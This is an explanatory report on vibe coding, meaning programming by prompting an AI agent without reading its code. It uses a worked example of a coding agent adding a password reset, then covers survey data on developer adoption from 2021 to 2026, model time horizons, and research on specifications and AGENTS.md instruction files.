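# Vibe coding: programming by prompt without reading the code, and the limits of AI agents on large codebases

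## What vibe coding is and how a coding agent works

Vibe coding is making software by telling an AI system in ordinary language what a program should do, running the result and asking for changes, without reading the code. The name comes from a post on X of 2 February 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. Willison (2025) copied the post to his weblog four days later, and people sometimes mistake that date for the date of the original.

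Karpathy described a kind of programming in which one can "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests into dictation software and accepted every change the tool proposed without reading it. He pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it did not, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he could no longer understand it without reading it for a while.

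He also set a limit, calling the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A year later he called the post a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet", according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on the practice (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). By then professional programmers were using the method, or something close to it, on software they meant to keep.

### Models, tokens and the harness

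A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and generates a likely continuation. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly add "mat"; given the opening of a Python function, it will add the rest of the function. Willison uses both examples in *How coding agents work* to make the point that the model writes code the same way it finishes a sentence. Before the model processes text, software converts it into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Companies that run models charge by the token. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's own coding agent.

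On its own, a model only returns text. It cannot open a file or start a program, and it keeps nothing between calls, so the program around it, called the harness, must resend the whole conversation each time. The harness also gives the model tools, manages what text the model receives and enforces limits on what it may do. A tool is a function the harness can run, for example to search files, edit them or execute a command. To use a tool, the model generates a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the function and gives its arguments. The harness recognises the format, runs the function, adds the result to the end of the conversation and calls the model again.

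A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Willison estimates that a crude version takes only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more work. In *What is agentic engineering?*, he argues that these agents differ from a chatbot that writes code because they can run what they write, and code that nobody has run is of limited value. An agent that runs the program also receives error messages directly, whereas Karpathy passed them back to the model himself.

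### One run, from request to report

Suppose a rowing club has a small web app for booking boats. Members log in with an email address and a password, and they often forget their passwords. The woman who looks after the app opens a coding agent in its code folder and types, "Add a password reset. Send people a link by email."

**The request.** Her two sentences are a small part of what the model receives. The harness puts other text before them: general instructions on how to behave, a list of the tools, the name of the folder the agent is working in and, if she keeps one, a file of standing notes about the project. She can read and edit the notes file, but the agent does not normally show her the general instructions, which may run to hundreds of lines.

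**The search.** The model's first output is a tool call, a search for the word "password". The harness runs it and returns a list of matching files. The model then makes calls to read the login page, the file that stores member accounts and the code that already emails booking confirmations. All this scrolls past in her terminal window, giving her a first chance to check the agent's work. Somebody who knows the app would notice if the agent had missed the email code, in which case it would probably write a duplicate. She could step in immediately, because a user can stop the agent with a keypress or type a correction that it takes in once the current tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

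The agent adds a page with a "Forgot your password?" form, a function that creates a random code and emails a link containing it, and a second page that accepts the code and a new password. It also writes three new tests. The harness can show a diff for each file, which lists the lines added, removed or altered. Its permission settings determine whether it waits for her approval before saving an edit. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so she can undo the edit, but it cannot undo actions on outside systems such as a remote database.

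**The test run.** A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run one piece of the software and compare the result with the expected one. The rowing app had twenty tests, and the agent added three, which check that the email goes out, that the new password works afterwards, and that the same link does not work a second time. The agent runs the whole suite. Twenty-two tests pass and the last one fails because the app accepted a used link. Her screen would show the count, the name of the failed test, and a few lines giving the expected and actual results. If one of the twenty old tests had failed instead, such as the one for ordinary logins, that would have been a regression, meaning that a later change had broken something that used to work.

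**The second edit.** The harness adds the failure message to the conversation, and the model generates a correction. Its diff is one line long, with a plus sign in front of the addition:

```diff
 def reset_password(code, new_password):
     member = find_member_by_reset_code(code)
     if member is None:
         return "This link is not valid."
     member.set_password(new_password)
+    member.reset_code = None
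     member.save()
```

The new line wipes the stored code once a member has used it. The agent runs the suite again and all twenty-three tests pass.

The run ends with a message to the user, something like "I added a password reset. Members receive a link by email, and each link works once. All tests pass." Bolin explains that the loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of another tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops work of this kind when it judges that it has finished or needs more information. The loop has no separate step that compares the closing message with the code. The message is the easiest part of the run to read, but it is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

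She then tries the feature. The email arrives, the link opens, and the new password works. A vibe coder stops here. But the program doesn't record when a link was created, so an unused link never expires. If a member asks for a reset and then remembers the old password, anyone who finds the link in that mailbox two years later can take over the account. None of the twenty-three tests covers this, and trying the feature on the day it was built would not reveal it. A programmer who had built login systems before would probably notice in the diff that the function that creates the reset code doesn't store the time with it.

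If the club had several volunteers working on the app, they could also check the agent's work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The work would sit on a branch, which GitHub describes as a parallel version of a project where people can work without disturbing the live one. She would then open a pull request, which proposes the change for checking before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists four things a reviewer finds there: the discussion, the successive saved versions of the change, the results of automatic checks such as tests, and the full diff, on which people can comment line by line. For someone working alone, this step is optional.

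By this point the conversation contains every search result, file and test report from the run, and the harness sends all of it back to the model with each call. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to exhaust the context window. Harnesses therefore replace a long conversation with a summary as it nears the limit. Anthropic warns that this can lose instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in the notes file. The problem hardly matters for an app as small as the rowing club's.

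### Where Willison and Fowler draw the line

Six weeks after Karpathy's post, the software developer Simon Willison worried that people were using the term for any code written with AI help. His *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) defines vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain to somebody else how it works, Willison calls the activity software development, even if a model wrote the code. On serious projects, he will not commit code he could not explain. By his definition, the same password reset could be vibe coding or software development, depending on what the club's volunteer did after the agent stopped.

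Willison supported vibe coding as long as the stakes were low. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by then, and he thought it was a good way for beginners to get small jobs done and for experienced developers to learn what models can do. He told newcomers to take special care with passwords and other secrets, private data, and services that bill by use. A password reset for other people's accounts is a clear example of what he was warning about.

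Martin Fowler, a longtime writer on software design, drew the same distinction in May 2026, when many programmers had models writing all their code. In *Vibe Coding*, Fowler (2026) treats Karpathy's phrase about forgetting the code as central to the method and the source of both its usefulness and its limits. Programmers who let a model write everything but review the code and care how it is organised are doing something different. In *Agentic Programming*, Fowler (2026) gives that practice its own name and stresses that people remain responsible for what the software does and how it works. He wants separate names because the consequences differ. In his view, unread code often has security and correctness problems, and it quickly becomes so badly organised that even a model has trouble changing it. This disorganisation is a form of technical debt, the extra future work that badly organised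 code creates even when it runs. He would keep vibe coding for disposable software whose few users understand the risks.

There is no settled name for programming in which a coding agent makes the edits but a programmer still reads the code and answers for it. Willison (2025) proposed "vibe engineering", half in jest, in *Vibe engineering*, then added a note in February 2026 that "agentic engineering" seemed to be becoming the preferred term. Fowler leans towards "agentic programming". This report uses "reviewed agentic coding". Agentic coding is any programming in which a coding agent makes the edits, whether or not a person reads them. Vibe coding is the part of it in which nobody reads the code and people judge the result by running it.

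### Three cases near the line

Suppose a programmer reads only the three new tests, finds them sensible and merges the change. By Fowler's definition, a vibe coder does not look at any of the code, so she would not count as one, since tests are code too. By Willison's rule she would, because she could not explain how the reset works. His rule seems the better guide here, because a test suite is a more careful way of running the program, and she is still judging the reset by what it does. So this is vibe coding, although she knows a good deal more than somebody who clicked through the feature once. Reading the tests might even have led her to ask why none of them mentions an expiry date.

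A programmer who has a second model read the code is harder to classify. The second model might well flag the missing expiry date, the agent would fix it, and the reset would be safer than one that a tired colleague had skimmed. Nor has this programmer forgotten the code in Karpathy's sense, since he took some trouble over its quality. Yet Willison and Fowler both write of people doing the reading, so by their definitions this is vibe coding. Whether that is right depends on what review is for. If it is only a way of finding faults, it should not matter who or what finds them. If it also exists so that somebody understands the software and can answer for it, a second model is not enough. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write for him, even in production software. He compares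 this with relying on another team's service without reading its source, but notes that a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code does not.

The clearest case of vibe coding is a non-programmer who cannot read the code at all. Willison and Fowler both count such people as vibe coders, and Fowler thinks the method suits them perfectly for applications that only they will use. Karpathy's post describes an expert who chose not to read the code and could have started again whenever the bugs got bad enough. The rowing club's volunteer, if she has never programmed, has no such fallback, and she may not know that reset links should expire. Both are vibe coding, because the definitions depend on whether people read the code, not whether they could, but their risks are quite different. Willison advises beginners to have someone more experienced look at anything that other people will use.

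In everyday use, though, "vibe coding" is now a common name for all agentic coding, reviewed or not. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complains that it has become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow under human oversight. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, found that of 239 sources on the subject, 33% treat it as agentic or semi-autonomous development, 24% as AI-assisted development in general and 14% as development by people who do not program, with some sources counted in more than one category. Most of these sources are blog posts, preprints and similar material, so the figures show how people write about the practice but are weak evidence of how programmers talk. Researchers also use the term loosely. Siddeeq and colleagues leave the amount of reading out of their minimum definition, so their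 review covers both people who read nothing and people who check everything. Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's boundary, but they note that productivity research has mostly measured programmers who direct an AI inside their editor and review its output, a group that his boundary excludes. A figure published about vibe coding may therefore describe people who read every change.

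## How programmers stopped reading diffs, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, programmers using AI tools routinely read the suggestions, because each was only a few lines long and they had to press a key to keep it. By 2026, a few well-known programmers were publishing software whose code they had mostly not read. Over those five years, the tools began writing more code per request, and programmers approved more of it at a time.

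### From single lines to "Accept All"

Editors were completing code long before language models did. Microsoft's IntelliSense, which arrived with Visual Basic 5.0 in 1996, looked up the functions available at a given point in a program and listed their names, so it could suggest only functions that already existed. In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a model trained on Python code from GitHub that could write a whole function from a short description. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) Michels and colleagues, who trace this history, report that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 test problems with one attempt at each.

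GitHub Copilot put that model inside the editor, first as a preview in June 2021 and then as a general release a year later. As the programmer typed code, or a comment such as "email the member a reset link", Copilot suggested a continuation in grey after the cursor. She read it and pressed the tab key to keep it, or kept typing to dismiss it. She approved a few lines at a time, at the spot where she was already working. The model failed most of its test problems, so accepting suggestions unread would soon have broken the program.

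Cursor, an editor that Anysphere released in 2023, moved the request into a chat panel beside the code. The programmer typed what she wanted in a sentence or two, and the model proposed edits, sometimes to several files. Cursor displayed them as a diff, and she kept or rejected them. She now wrote much less of the code but still had to judge it, which took more effort than before because a request that took ten seconds to type might return two hundred lines.

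Karpathy was using Cursor with one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models when he wrote his February 2025 post, which Fowler reprints. He wrote that he always chose "Accept All", which keeps every proposed edit at once. Cursor still showed him the diffs, but he chose not to read them. In one example, he asked for the padding on a sidebar to be halved, a change he could check by looking at the sidebar. Michels and colleagues date the habit to late 2024 at the latest, when Cursor and the Sonnet models became good enough for this kind of conversation to flow. Karpathy's post named the habit "vibe coding" and drew about 4.5 million views. Merriam-Webster listed the term the next month, and Collins made it word of the year in November.

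### Agents in the terminal, then many at once

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, both released in 2025, run in a terminal window without an editor. The programmer types a task, reads the output as it scrolls past, and then reads the closing message. Once she has allowed edits for the whole session, she mostly has to approve only commands. She can agree to run the tests without having any opinion about the code, and if she wants to see the diff, she has to look for it.

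Programmers who work this way can easily start a second agent while the first one runs. Peter Steinberger, then an independent developer, gave the best-known account of doing so in December 2025. According to a summary of his *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, he no longer reads much code. He watches the agents' output go by and saves his attention for architecture and design, including the choice of programming language. He says he is limited by how fast the models run and how much hard thinking a problem needs. Michels and colleagues describe him adding tasks to a queue faster than the agents can clear it, without following each one to the end. The newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* said in early 2026 that its author had never seen one person ship more code. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and Michels and colleagues advise reading his later posts with that interest in mind.

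In May 2026, three developers at OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Steinberger created, handed code review to agents as well. They ran about a hundred Codex agents to review every pull request, bug report and commit. OpenAI's bill for thirty days came to $1,305,088.81, which the developers defended as the deliberate cost of heavy automation.

Thorsten Ball, who works on the coding agent Amp, described a similar practice in late 2026. He and his colleagues ask an agent for "irrefutable proof" that its change works. The agent can release the change, watch how it behaves and read the logs, and it can do nearly everything else Ball can except write to the database. He says that asking for proof made him question the value of looking at code at all. One of his readers, who had also stopped reading code line by line, replied that passing tests do not show whether the agent picked the right structure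 for a change. That reader still reviews architectural decisions.

Few programmers worked like this in the spring of 2026. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% of agent users ran a single agent, 17% ran several specialised agents, and 16% ran several that overlapped or worked together. Most respondents (60%) blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own.

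### What professionals did in 2025

Most professional developers seem to have kept reading diffs in 2025, the year vibe coding became famous. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience work with agents on tasks they chose themselves. The study ran from August to October 2025, with 45-minute sessions. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. When they disliked something, five of the nine prompted the agent to fix it, and the other four edited the code by hand.

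All nine were working in a field they knew. Three others, working in unfamiliar fields, specified what they wanted, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read the result. One of them was building a login system. The three still watched what the agent decided, tested what the program did and refused some of the outside packages that the agent tried to install. The remaining developer wrote his own changes and used the agent mainly to explain an unfamiliar codebase.

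This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The researchers recruited 12 of the 13 participants through their own contacts, only five participants were working on production software, and people probably read more carefully when watched. But the researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who reported having to change the agent's code about half the time on average, which is hard to do without reading at least some of it. However, the three observed participants who read less were the ones least able to judge the code, and they are also among the professionals the title describes.

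Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that nearly 72% of respondents to the company's annual survey said vibe coding was not part of their professional work, and another 5% rejected it emphatically. The survey described vibe coding as "generating entire applications from prompts" and did not mention reading, so an employee who let an agent alter an existing program and merged the result unread could honestly have answered no. Only 31% of respondents used agents at work, and 14% used them every day, so most had little occasion to stop reading an agent's diffs.

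### After November 2025

Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He places the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same month, though Epoch AI's table of models gives 11 December. He borrows Willison's description of a small improvement that took models across an invisible line and made many harder coding problems possible. The entry also includes a first-person account by someone who, after almost forty years of programming, wrote a last line of code by hand in late 2025 without noticing at the time. Karpathy put the change slightly later. In a February 2026 post, which Willison (2026) copied to his weblog, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since".

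Those are the impressions of enthusiasts, but surveys from the following months support them. In the April survey, 37% of respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025, and the share who used them at all rose from 31% to 59%. The two samples differ, though, and the share who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%, which is odd if everyone was moving in one direction. Sampling alone can't explain such a large increase in daily use, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

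Stack Overflow's full *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) followed in the summer, with 30,903 responses. The company's announcement, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), gives the share of AI users working with coding agents as 66%. According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026), the answer they ticked covered "programming assistants or agents", so the figure also includes people who only accept suggested lines and can't be compared directly with April's 59%.

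Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share of developers using any AI tool as 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. This series can't simply be extended to 2026 because, according to Our World in Data, the question changed that year from asking about the "development process" to asking about the respondent's "role at work". Our World in Data also notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

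The 2026 answers on trust better suggest how far people had stopped checking AI output. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% trust it when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 12% do not trust it for most tasks. Only 6.6% would trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Two thirds use AI to generate code in areas they already know, and a fifth use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. People can verify output by running it, so even the 48% may not be reading code.

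JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including its own agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). The developers estimated how the code they had produced for work in the previous month was written. On average, agents wrote about 47% of it in full, and people wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% with none. The total exceeds 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. About 22% said that agents wrote more than four fifths of their code. Developers who mainly program in C or C++ still wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand.

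The same survey found that 90% of professionals used a coding agent at least once a week and 68% used one daily, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (*「毎日使う68％」*, 2026). The share of Copilot, which began by suggesting lines of code, fell from 29% to 21% in a year, while that of Claude Code, which began as an agent, rose from 18% to 39% in about half a year.

Companies also publish their own figures. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Libnanews, drawing on an August 2026 post by Uber's engineers, reports that Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measures code and Uber counts proposed changes, which can be any size. If agents open seven pull requests of ten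 lines each and people open three of two hundred lines each, agents have opened 70% of the pull requests but written about 10% of the code.

Both companies are also describing their own systems, and Anthropic is describing its own product. Neither percentage measures how much of the code people read, because a line counts the same whether or not anyone reviewed it. At Uber, people still approve changes or take over at some points in the process.

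There is less evidence on whether programmers stopped reading code. JetBrains asked developers in mid-2025 and again in mid-2026 which jobs they would leave to AI. The share willing to hand over code review entirely rose from 33% to 43%, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026). The share willing to hand over writing application logic, the code that carries out what the program is for, rose from 18% to 50%. These figures measure willingness, so they don't show how many developers had stopped reviewing code.

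### Why people read less

In part of the market, many of the people now making software cannot read code. Tools such as Lovable and Replit build an application from a description, and Stack Overflow's April survey found use of each up by 22 percentage points since 2025. These users never read diffs, so they don't explain why programmers stopped. Among professionals, heavy use of agents is most common in the most experienced group. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) reports from the JetBrains survey that agents write more than 80% of the code for 25% of developers with six or more years of experience, compared with 17% of those with three to five years and 18% of those with one or two.

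The effect on newcomers may matter more in the long run. Anthropic ran an experiment in which 52 engineers, most of them junior, used a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of understanding straight afterwards, against 67% for those without, as Libnanews reports. This suggests that people can finish a task with an assistant and come out less able to judge the code, though one short session can't show that anyone's skills declined. Beginners are also more likely to rate the AI's solutions above their own, with 60% of developers with one or two years' experience doing so, compared with 47% of those with sixteen years or more, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese report on a later JetBrains publication.

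Better models are a stronger explanation, and the best evidence that models improved comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In the table below, the first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fourth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as of May 2026.

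| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The early values are a little high. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last value is only a lower bound, because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, the horizon grew about fivefold between the month of Karpathy's post and the month Fowler picks out. This growth fits the timing of the change better than any other available explanation.

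A longer time horizon also gives programmers a reason to read less. Most requests are short, and a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time will usually complete a ten-minute one. A programmer who finds nothing wrong in fifty small diffs in a row will be tempted to skip the next. But the same model fails half of its five-hour tasks, so its horizon doesn't justify accepting a day's worth of its work unread. The horizon also measures only whether the model completed the task, not how well it organised the code.

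Better models do not fully explain why people stopped reading the code, because many still do not trust it. Sonar found that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar sells tools that check code automatically, so it has an interest in that gap, and developers who do not "fully" trust the code may still mostly trust it. Still, some people are evidently skipping a check that they think the code needs, and pressure to produce more would explain why.

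Marc Backes, a senior engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), says his manager doesn't push him to use AI. The pressure comes from an industry where writing code, and even reading it, has become "the old way". In the JetBrains survey, 79% of developers expected employers to require skill with AI tools, up from 59% in 2024. Ball hears from people at other companies who have ten pull requests waiting for approval, and he sees the wait as a sign that those companies have fallen behind.

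The effects of pressure and better models are hard to separate, because an agent that writes code faster also makes reading it the slow part of the job. IT之家 reports that 58% of developers spend more time on review than before, but they could be reading more code and still leaving a growing share of it unread. Some developers also have no colleague to review their pull requests. The share of Stack Overflow respondents who work entirely on their own rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a single year.

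## Telling an agent what to build

A programmer who does not read the diff can still influence the program through what she types before the agent starts and what she notices when she runs the result. If she leaves something out of the request, she has to catch it afterwards or accept whatever the agent did.

### What a six-word request leaves open

A coding agent can turn the request "Build an expense tracker with logins" into a working program, in which the user opens an account, adds a lunch receipt and sees it in a list. To do this, the agent has to settle dozens of questions that the request does not mention.

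| Question | Two reasonable answers | What the user sees on day one | What would reveal the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see whose expenses? | Only the owner, or the owner and a manager | Her own list | Opening one account's expense from another account |
| What happens when a session expires? | She logs in and carries on, or she loses what she was typing | Nothing, because the session is new | Leaving a half-filled form open overnight |
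| How does the app round money? | Each receipt separately, or only the total | Plausible totals | A calculator |
| What remains after deletion? | Nothing, or a hidden copy | The expense disappears | Looking in the database |

The access fault is easy to make. The page for a single expense might have an address ending in /expenses/41. If the code checks that the visitor has logged in but not that expense 41 belongs to her, any user can read a stranger's receipts by changing the number, even though her own list of expenses looks correct.

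Rounding errors are small and also produce no warning. Suppose the app shows totals without sales tax, and somebody enters ten receipts of €9.99 that include 20% tax. Each is worth €8.325 before tax. Adding first and rounding last gives €83.25. Rounding each receipt up to €8.33 gives €83.30, and rounding exact halves to the nearest even digit, a common default in programming languages, gives €83.20. A careful user could catch this, the access fault and the lost form by running the program, if she thought to try. Running it would not show her how the app handles deletion, because both versions look the same on the screen.

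When a request leaves a design choice open, the model falls back on its defaults, which are fairly similar across agents. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to extend a small web application after removing all relevant examples from it. For each of six design choices, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text, all four agents favoured the same option.

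Agents sometimes ask the user for clarification instead of guessing. An article in the Swiss trade publication Inside IT, written from the point of view of Amazon's Kiro team, overstates the problem by claiming that agents do not ask and simply decide. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for operating computer systems, found that one small OpenAI model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of cases in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another, OpenCode. The study suggests this is possibly because OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. The vaguest requests did not produce the most questions, because they gave the model nothing concrete to ask about.

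Agents can sometimes finish a task despite missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that supplying the information would raise success by about 15 percentage points where the goal was unclear and by 8 where background was missing. Supplying a missing constraint would raise completion by only 1.2 points, although agents would respect the constraints somewhat more often. All four questions in the table concern constraints of this kind, so a finished expense tracker does not show that the agent answered them as its user would have.

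Extra questions from the agent can waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant answers, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 underspecified programming tasks.

### The same request with rules and tests

A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, precise enough to check the result against. Inside IT suggests settling four things in writing before an agent starts: who has the problem, how people will recognise and test a finished result, what limits apply, and what is out of scope. For a small firm, that might produce this:

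```text
For: twelve staff, and the bookkeeper who repays them each month.

Rules
1. Staff see only their own expenses. The bookkeeper sees all expenses but cannot change any.
2. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity, but a half-filled form is still there after the next login.
3. For totals without tax, the app adds the receipts first, then rounds once to the nearest cent.
4. A deleted expense disappears from view at once. After 30 days, the app erases it and the photo of the receipt.

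Acceptance tests
1. Anna adds an expense. Ben logs in, opens its address and
   gets "not found".
2. Anna types half an expense and waits 31 minutes. She logs in
   again and finds what she had typed.
3. Ten receipts of 9.99, with 20% tax included, total 83.25
   without tax.
4. Anna deletes an expense. On day 31 neither the database nor
   the photo folder contains it.

Out of scope: bank connections, foreign currencies.
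```

With the six-word request, you could check only whether something like an expense tracker with logins exists. Now each rule has an acceptance test, a check agreed in advance that the finished program must pass. Anna and Ben can run tests 1 to 3 by hand without reading any code. For test 4, a person or an agent has to look in the database and set the clock forward. An agent can also automate all four tests, but if it misreads a rule, it may repeat the mistake in the test.

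The specification still has gaps. None of the tests covers the bookkeeper. Rule 3 does not specify how to round an exact half cent, so a single receipt of €9.99 could show as €8.32 or €8.33. Writing even this much requires knowing which questions to ask. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), an account of a software project course, concludes that spec-driven development demands more expertise than vibe coding.

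### Plans and specification tools

A user who does not want to write the rules can ask the agent for a plan. Claude Code and several other harnesses let the agent read the code, list the steps it intends to take and wait for approval. Reading the plan takes a few minutes. If it includes "add a page for each expense, open to anyone logged in", the user can object before any code exists, but a plan that only lists "add logins" doesn't show who will be able to see each expense.

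The professional developers whom Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 relied heavily on plans. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), summarising that study, reports plans of more than 70 steps, of which the developers gave the agent only about two per prompt. This shows how careful developers work, but not whether plans improve the result. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that if a plan exists only in the conversation, teammates cannot review the intent behind the work after the session ends, and later agents cannot read it.

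Specification-driven tools therefore keep that intent in files. In Kiro, Amazon's programming environment, the agent drafts a requirements document, a design and a task list, and the developer checks each one. GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution", a file of principles for the whole project, followed by a specification, a plan and tasks. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), drawing on Böckeler's comparison of these tools, reports that Spec Kit produces roughly eight files per specification, with extensive checklists. Developers who choose not to read code may therefore still have a lot of text to read.

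Böckeler sorts the tools by what happens to the specification. People may discard it after the first build (spec-first), update it along with the code (spec-anchored), or edit it instead of the code and regenerate the program from it (spec-as-source). According to *The Spec Growth Engine*, Kiro and Spec Kit are spec-first in practice, although Spec Kit aims to go further. A specification soon stops matching the code if nobody updates it. Böckeler also observed that the model's output still varies from run to run, no matter how precise the specification is.

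These tools have spread much faster than evidence about them. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all first saved in 2025 or later. These counts are a poor measure of use, since one automated account published 13,749 repositories, one for each app it generated. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools. The practitioners reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took more time. Many used specifications only for some work, mainly new features. Some of the benefit may come from having to work out what one wants before delegating a task.

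Those reports come from people who chose the method. The earlier studies that Agarwal and colleagues list are mostly small. They include one study of four projects, another of 14 students, and evaluations of two frameworks by their own creators. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a guide to writing specifications, calls benchmarks of how agents interpret and act on its guidance an urgent research priority. One practitioner quoted there gave a reason for writing specifications that no benchmark would measure: "To take responsibility for something, I must understand it."

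### Standing instructions and examples

Some decisions, such as storing money in whole cents, apply to every task in a project. Programmers put these decisions in an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to each request. Some harnesses also load instruction files from subfolders when the agent reads code there, as *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes.

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of them. The median set of instructions was 818 words long, and about half the sets included a rule to verify work before declaring it done. About 74% of the instructions came without a reason, which makes it hard for a later reader to judge whether they still apply.

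The best-known test of these files found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked with no file, with a model-written file and, in the less-known projects, with the developers' own file. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% in the popular projects and 2% in the less-known ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Model-written files also raised the cost by 20% to 23%.

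The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The general descriptions of the codebase that many files contain did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out files written by models and to write down only what an agent could not learn from the project's existing documentation. Their models date from 2025, but Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer ones. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri attributed the near misses to engineering mistakes that a file of project facts would not have prevented. With only 17 tasks, though, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

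Khatri also found one case where an instruction file saved time. When the file included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished about a quarter sooner. Lulla and colleagues, whose work Khatri cites, also found that agents ran for less time and produced less output with instruction files.

These experiments tested whether the code worked, but most rules in an instruction file concern how it should work. Zhu and colleagues measured which of two designs agents chose, using tests that accepted either. When every existing example went against the agents' usual choice, the agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 trials. Agents copied a design in 347 of 360 trials when the three files using it handled the same kind of record as the new code, but in 13 of 360 when the files handled another kind. The task description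 asked agents to follow existing conventions, so they might copy less without that request.

The researchers then tested cases where the existing code conflicted with the design they wanted. When a written rule said that it took precedence over the existing code, the agent produced working code in the desired design in 59 of 60 trials. It did so in 38 trials when the request included a code example, and in none without guidance. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the count from 0 to 117 out of 120. For the expense tracker, a line about whole cents would probably work, even though it would not make a weak model better at programming.

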